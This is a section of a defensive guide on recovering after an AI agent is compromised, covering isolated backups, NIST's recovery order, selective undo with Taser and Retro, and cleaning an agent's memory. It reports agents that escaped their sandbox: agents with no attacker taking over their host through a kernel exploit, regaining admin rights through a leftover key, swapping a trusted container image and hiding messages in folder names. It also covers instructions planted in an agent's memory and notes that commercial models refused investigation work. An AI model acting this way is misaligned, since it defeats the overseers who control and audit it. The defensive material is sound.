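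### Backups that the agent cannot delete

Snapshots are of little use if an attacker can delete them with the same key as the original data. PocketOS appeared to have lost its backups this way, until Railway recovered the data. A company can separate the two as follows:

1. It keeps backups in a different account, with its own administrators and keys.
2. A backup program in that account copies the company's data using a credential that can only read it. The agent and the systems it works on have no key to the backup account.
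3. It puts every copy under a retention lock, like the one for logs.
4. Staff regularly restore a copy to a test machine to check that it works.

Separate keys protect the backups if the attacker controls only the agent. The lock is meant to protect them if the attacker also steals a backup administrator's password.

As with logs, a short lock can expire before anyone notices the attack. If the company discovers the 12-day attack on its contracts 25 days after it ended, the newest clean copy is 37 days old. With a 30-day lock, an attacker with the right password could already have deleted that copy.

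Longer locks need more storage, but saving only the changes takes much less space than saving full copies. If each of the 20,000 contracts takes up 50 KB, a full copy is 1 GB and 60 daily copies take 60 GB. One full copy plus 59 days of changes, at 150 contracts a day, takes about 1.4 GB. However, damage to the one full copy could make all the changes saved after it useless, so a company might make a new full copy every week.

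An attacker with full administrator rights could turn off version history, stop new backups and approve the agent's requests. Undo systems that run under the agent's own account or on its machine are especially vulnerable to this. Locked copies in a separate account are less vulnerable, because the attacker can't remove those that already exist. With a 60-day lock, an attacker who stops the backups has to stay unnoticed for 60 days before the last clean copy loses its protection. An alarm for a missed daily backup would make that difficult, provided it runs outside the systems the attacker controls. An attacker who takes over the storage provider itself could still defeat the lock, so a company may want to keep another copy of its most important records offline.

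The power to restore data also needs protection. An attacker who can't delete a backup might use an old one to overwrite the live database, which would destroy weeks of work. The company should require a second person's approval for large restores and take a new snapshot before each one.

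## Recovering after a compromise

A company can restore its records from a clean backup, but an attacker who still has access can alter them again the same day. The company therefore has to shut the attacker out before it restores anything.

In 2012, when NIST published the previous edition of its guide to handling incidents, organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) covers recovery in more detail. Both guides deal with computer incidents in general.

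### The order of work

Applied to an AI agent, NIST's advice leads to roughly this order:

1. Stop the agent without erasing its transcript or memory.
2. Copy the logs and disks.
3. Cancel the agent's credentials and every secret it could read.
4. Compare accounts, roles and keys with a known-good state, meaning a copy that the company has established predates the compromise.
5. Date the first harmful act.
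6. Restore the data.
7. Check the result.
8. Return the agent to service.

Operators should stop the agent first because the damage grows while it runs. In the running example, each extra day adds three or four false contracts. Many agents run in containers, isolated workspaces whose files may disappear when they shut down, so operators should pause a container and copy its contents before shutting it down. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software halt an infected container automatically, and a company that does this should have the software save a copy first. Operators also have to pause the agent's scheduled tasks and any sub-agents it started.

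Investigators sometimes want to leave an attacker active for a while to learn more. In its recovery guide, NIST warns that starting recovery too early can alert attackers, who may then change their methods and become harder to follow. Investigators can move the attacker into a sandbox and watch. Nelson and colleagues advise asking the legal department first, and warn that the attacker may use the delay to break into other systems. If the agent can make payments or delete records, the company should at least remove those powers immediately.

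Investigators should make copies before repairing anything, because repairs destroy evidence. Correcting a vendor's account number, for example, erases the false one, which may be the best clue to who received the money. Investigators should also log their own actions so nobody mistakes their changes for the attacker's. If the attacker might be able to read the company's email, they should discuss the work by phone or in person.

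The company has to replace every secret the agent could read, even if there is no record of the agent using it, because the attacker may have copied it for later. It should first cut off the attacker's access to its secret store, or the attacker can read the new secrets as soon as the company saves them. At this stage, disabling suspicious accounts is better than deleting them because investigators may still need their details.

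NIST advises that the server that checks identities often has to be restored before files and email, because other systems rely on it to decide who may log in. Even if a company restores its whole directory of accounts, the recovery could still fail if the attacker kept one account that can manage the directory. Attackers can also return through a forgotten administrator account, a management tool or part of the system that issues keys. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access in a similar way, using a leftover signing key.

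Some differences from the known-good state will be legitimate. Suppose the company finds 14 new accounts and nine new role memberships. If staff can match 21 of these 23 changes to approved requests, they can disable the other two and investigate them.

### Dating the attack

The company can use the date of the first harmful act to choose a backup that predates it. Before recovery starts in earnest, NIST wants investigators to have a basic idea of what the attacker wanted, or an expert's confirmation that the aim isn't apparent. They should also be highly confident that they know how the attacker keeps getting in, or that the attacker doesn't intend to return. If an extortionist sets a deadline, they may have to start before meeting these conditions.

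Knowing the attacker's aim helps the recovery team decide where to look. An attacker who wanted money probably changed bank details, while one who wanted to spy may have changed only permissions.

After an agent is compromised, a company may need to restore the agent's memory from an earlier date than the files the agent altered. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a procurement agent's memory on 1 March, telling it to start altering contracts on 20 March. The company could restore the contracts from a 19 March copy, but it would need a copy of the memory from before 1 March, because the 19 March copy of the memory would already contain the instruction.

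### Full restore or selective undo

Nelson and colleagues advise weighing speed, precision and reliability when choosing between restoring all files and restoring only the affected ones. In the running example, the simplest choice is to restore all 20,000 contracts from the backup from just before the attack. The alternative, selective undo, reverses the harmful changes and keeps the legitimate ones made in the same period.

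| Method | False changes removed | Genuine changes lost | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restore | 40 | 1,800 | A clean backup |
| Selective undo | 40 | None | The old values and a trustworthy record of what caused each change |

At five minutes each, re-entering the 1,800 genuine edits would take 150 hours. If the company discovered the attack 25 days after it ended, a full restore would lose 37 days of genuine edits. At 150 edits a day, that is 5,550 edits, which would take about 463 hours to re-enter.

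The table assumes that the record of causes is perfect. With an imperfect one, selective undo will reverse some genuine changes and miss some false ones. If it wrongly reverses *g* genuine changes and misses *b* false ones, it costs less than a full restore only when

*b* × *L* < (1,800 − *g*) × *r*

Here *L* is the average loss from a false contract that stays in use, and *r* is the cost of re-entering a genuine edit. Suppose the company finds 38 of the 40 false changes, wrongly reverses 20 genuine ones and pays €4 for each edit it re-enters. The right-hand side is 1,780 × €4 = €7,120, so selective undo is cheaper only if the two missed contracts cost less than €3,560 each on average. A single diverted payment could easily cost more, so even a record that identifies 95% of the false changes may not be good enough.

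A company can also combine the two methods by restoring the backup as a separate copy and comparing it with the live records field by field. If the attacker changed only bank details and the agent makes six genuine bank changes a day, 112 records will have a new account number, 72 from genuine changes and 40 from the attack. The company puts back the old number in all 112, keeps the other 1,728 genuine edits and phones the 112 vendors. The calls take about 19 hours at ten minutes each.

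This combination works without a record of causes, so it is attractive when the agent may have tampered with the logs. It fails if the attacker also changed prices or delivery terms. Staff should therefore check some of the 1,728 other edits against purchase requests, starting with the most valuable contracts.

### Taser: following the effects of an attack

Researchers have built systems that record causes automatically. Goel, Po and colleagues (2005), in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, describe one for the files on a Linux computer. It works as follows:

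1. A recorder in the kernel logs operations on files, programs and network connections, and sends the log to a second machine.
2. After an attack, an administrator points to something known to be bad, such as a malicious file. Taser traces backwards through the log to possible sources, and the administrator chooses the real one, such as the attacker's login.
3. Taser traces forwards from that source. It marks a file as tainted if a tainted program wrote to it, and marks a program as tainted if it read a tainted file.
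4. For each tainted file, Taser takes an earlier copy and replays only the legitimate changes.

Forward tracing can flag far too much legitimate activity. In one test, the attacker edited the computer's password file. Every later login read that file, so Taser marked all those sessions as tainted and would have undone their work. Goel and colleagues let administrators exempt particular files and ignore weaker links, such as a program reading a tainted file's name. These exceptions preserve more legitimate work but can miss some of the attacker's changes.

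They tested Taser on six cases of attack or administrator error while simulated users worked on a photo website. These are the results for recovery one day later:

| Case | Changes to undo | Legitimate changes lost with a full restore | Strict rules: legitimate changes lost / harmful changes missed | Loosest rules: legitimate changes lost / harmful changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal pictures stored | 507 | 633 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
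| Project files deleted | 739 | 1,877 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Grades altered | 167 | 1,106 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Database altered | 3 | 814 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Software installed in the wrong place | 350 | 1,542 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Account with a weak password | 39 | 1,366 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Taser preserved far more work than a full restore. The strict rules missed nothing, but their results here are better than they would be in a new attack, because the researchers chose some exemptions after seeing what went wrong without them. Goel and colleagues recommend running several sets of rules and comparing the results. Changes that every set marks as harmful are probably harmful, and a person can check the few on which the sets disagree.

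With Taser, recovery took under five minutes one day after an attack and about an hour after a week, with similar accuracy. Bacs, Vermeulen and colleagues (2012) argue in *System-level Support for Intrusion Recovery* that recovery gets harder the longer an attack goes unnoticed. The Taser results are only weak evidence against this, because the attacks were small and the website's workload was steady. On a busy company's systems, other programs would have more time to use the false data.

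Taser would be a poor fit for the procurement example because it works on whole files, and a database may keep thousands of records in one file. When an attacker deleted database records, Taser returned the affected files to their state before the deletion, but it could not recover the legitimate updates that came afterwards. If all 20,000 contracts were in one file, Taser would lose every genuine edit made after the first false one. To avoid this, the company would need to record what caused the changes to each contract.

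### Retro: running legitimate work again

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system built to correct legitimate work affected by an attack. Retro first undoes the attacker's action, then finds the programs that used the result and reruns them with corrected input.

Retro skips a program if the correction does not affect it. For example, an attacker might add an account to the password file before an employee, Alice, logs in. The login program reads the file but needs only Alice's entry, which the attacker did not change. Taser's strict rules would treat Alice's session as tainted unless an administrator exempted the file, while Retro can leave the session as it is.

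This check reduced the number of files, programs and program functions that Retro had to repair from 724 to seven in a real attack that the researchers recorded on a decoy computer. The attacker had changed the administrator's password.

Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the researchers' tests, including the six cases from the Taser study. Six recoveries needed no human help. Two required the user to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two required the user to redo some work by hand. The hardest attack replaced the login program, so every later session depended on the attacker's version. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that repeating all those sessions would not be practical on a real system.

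Recording everything was expensive on the computers of 2010:

| Workload | Slowdown on one processor core | Log per day |
|---|---|---|
| Website for submitting research papers | 35% | 4 GB |
| Heavy workloads, such as continuously compiling software | 89–127% | 100–150 GB |

A 2 TB disk holds more than a year of logs at 4 GB a day, but only about two weeks at 150 GB a day. If an attacker stays hidden for longer than the logs last, their changes can't be fully undone. Giving Retro a second core removed nearly all of the website's slowdown.

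Retro works on only one computer. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich later described an early prototype, DARE, that extends the method to attacks that spread between machines. Repairing the damage from the procurement agent would require something similar, because its contracts, payments and email are probably on different systems.

Taser and Retro also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the kernel, which does the recording. That assumption is weaker now. OpenAI says that on 19 July 2026 its agents, with no attacker involved, adapted a published exploit for a Linux kernel flaw and took control of the machine they were running on. An agent that can do this might be able to falsify the records that a repair system needs.

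A language model is also less predictable to rerun than ordinary software, because it may produce different text from the same input. If the company had the procurement agent repeat all 1,800 genuine edits, the agent could make new mistakes. The company would be safer keeping the edits that used only clean information and repeating only those that relied on a false record.

### Cleaning the agent's memory and instructions

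Restoring the contracts doesn't remove the attacker's instruction from the agent's memory. The instruction could also be in a shared document, a tool description, a scheduled task or a file of instructions that the agent reads when it starts.

Searching for the attacker's exact words may miss some copies of the instruction, because the agent could have summarised it in different words in a later note. A model reads everything in its context together, so any note from a session that loaded the planted text could contain part of it. If the agent loads the text every time it starts, a strict rule like Taser's would mark every later note as tainted, and selective undo would preserve none of them.

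An agent's notes are usually much easier to replace than contracts. The company can keep a copy of the agent's memory as evidence, then restart the agent with an empty memory or a version saved before the text was planted. Staff can then check the facts they still need against trusted records and add them back. They should also compare the agent's instruction files and tool descriptions with approved versions.

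Sometimes the problem may be in the model. After agents compromised OpenAI's package server, the company revoked their credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes they had used and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026. The next day, agents built a new message board on the server by hiding messages in folder names. No attacker was involved. OpenAI had trained these agents' model while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet. That training may have taught the model to look for such a channel, and repairing the server could not undo that.

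By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work using that family of models and restricted access to the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that it had since found. A company that trains a model on its own agents' transcripts may face a similar problem after an attack. It should remove the compromised sessions from the training data and go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on them.

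### Other agents and people who used the false records

If the company corrects only the database, an agent with an old copy of the false account number could write it back. A payment program may also have queued a transfer to that account.

The company should pause the agents that share the data and correct every agent's copy before restarting any of them. If the database logs reads as well as edits, staff can list every program that read a false record between the attack and the repair. They should check payments first, because a bank may still be able to stop a recent transfer.

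People can also spread false records, and software may leave no trace of this. NIST's recovery guide gives the example of someone who mails a result from one system to a colleague, who types it into another. Retro partly solves this problem by emailing users a comparison of the old and corrected output if the repair changes what they would have seen on their screens. A company could similarly send each affected employee the false values they saw and the correct ones.

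### Using AI to investigate and repair

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the July 2026 intrusion, which was carried out by AI agents that no attacker was directing. Language models sorted its security alerts, and several related alerts together revealed the intrusion. Its analysis agents then worked out the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity.

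The commercial models' refusals forced Hugging Face to switch to a model on its own machines during the investigation. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. Testing it on logs from an old attack would show whether it refuses the work and how much evidence it misses.

An agent that only analyses evidence can work without permission to change anything, but a repair agent has to edit contracts, cancel keys and disable accounts, so it needs the powers that an attacker most wants. It may also follow instructions that the attacker planted in the evidence.

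Dividing the work reduces this risk. One agent reads the evidence and lists the record numbers to restore, but has no permission to edit the records. After a person approves the list, an ordinary program copies those records from a protected backup. An agent taken over by planted text can still leave false contracts off the list or include genuine ones, but it can't enter a new account number. To catch omissions, staff can compare the list with all 1,840 changed records and check some that the agent left out.

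### When to rebuild

A company can repair a compromised machine by finding and removing the attacker's changes, or it can erase the machine and rebuild it. Rebuilding is safer if the attacker had full control of the machine, because they could have altered the tools staff would use to inspect it. Rebuilding also makes sense when the logs are unreliable, or when it takes less time than a proper search.

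Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and gained full control of at least one machine. According to Hugging Face, its other repairs were to:

- close the two routes through which a malicious dataset could run code
- replace the affected credentials and begin replacing others as a precaution
- tighten the rules on what can run in its clusters
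- change its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week

The last change matters because the agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. If they had contained malicious code, customers could have installed it long after Hugging Face repaired its own machines.

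Rebuilding a system removes an attacker's code only if the software used for the rebuild is clean. During the same incident, agents on OpenAI's package server replaced the stored copy of a trusted container image with their own version, under the same name. A machine that started from that copy would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, but a company rebuilding its systems from such a server could reinstall the attacker's code. It should compare each image's hash with a hash it keeps elsewhere.

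Rebuilding may not be enough if a highly sophisticated attacker's methods remain partly unknown. Nelson and colleagues say it may then be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Few companies will need to do this after an attack on an agent in a cloud service, where the provider owns the hardware.

Rebuilding machines doesn't repair data. If the company connects a new server to the old contract database, the 40 false contracts will still be there. Most companies therefore have to rebuild the machines and repair the records separately. *Pushing Boulders Uphill*, a study by Locasto, Burnside and Bethea of three compromises of a medium-sized network, found that human factors added to the technical difficulties of recovery.

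### Recovering without logs

Daily backups can replace some of the information in a deleted log. Suppose a vendor reports that the company has a false account number on file, and the company has 60 daily backups. Staff check the middle one. If it has the correct number, the change came after that backup; otherwise, it came before. Each check halves the range of possible dates, so about six checks will find the day of the change, provided the number changed only once.

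This shows only that the attack began no later than that day, because the attacker may have altered other contracts earlier. Comparing each backup with the next lists the records that changed each day. It won't show who changed them or why, and it will miss any change that the attacker reversed before the next backup.

Staff can then check the changed records against evidence the agent could not alter, such as signed contracts, bank statements and the vendors' own files. If no clean backup exists, they can check each contract when its next payment is due. At 60 payments a day and ten minutes per check, this takes ten staff hours a day. The company can then prevent further theft without waiting months for a review of all 20,000 contracts, although errors in rarely used contracts could remain for a long time.

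When the logs are gone, the company can't tell which secrets the attacker copied, so it has to replace every secret the agent could reach. It should also build a new list of accounts from staff records and known software needs, and disable any account not on it. This will probably break a few old programs that nobody remembered, but staff can fix them as they fail.

NIST accepts that full recovery may be impractical, for example when any of an organisation's stored, switched-off virtual machines might be compromised. The organisation could end the recovery once it has a system that automatically detects an affected machine when someone starts it. The procurement company could similarly flag every unchecked contract and block payments on it until someone confirms the details.

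### Returning the agent to service

Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, then checking the restored systems before they go online. The company also has to fix the original weakness. If an emailed instruction can still make the procurement agent change a bank account, the attacker can send another email.

Staff can test the repair by giving the attacker's message to a copy of the agent with simulated tools. One successful test proves little, because a model may resist an instruction once and follow it the next time. If the message still works in 10% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is

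1 − 0.9ⁿ

It takes 29 tests to raise this chance to 95%. Staff should also try different wordings, since an attacker is unlikely to send exactly the same message again.

The agent can then return in stages. At first it might only read contracts, then suggest edits for a person to approve, and later make routine edits on its own. Changes to bank details should still need approval. NIST treats recovery as a matter of degree, so the company can resume its most important work before restoring all the agent's permissions.

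Before ending the recovery, the company might require two weeks of routine edits with no unexplained changes. The agent would make 2,100 genuine edits in that time, and an attacker still active at the old rate would add about 47 false ones. Checking a random tenth of the edits would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 47, and would take about 18 hours at five minutes per edit. An attacker who knew about the check could wait until it ended, so the company should keep checking a smaller sample afterwards.
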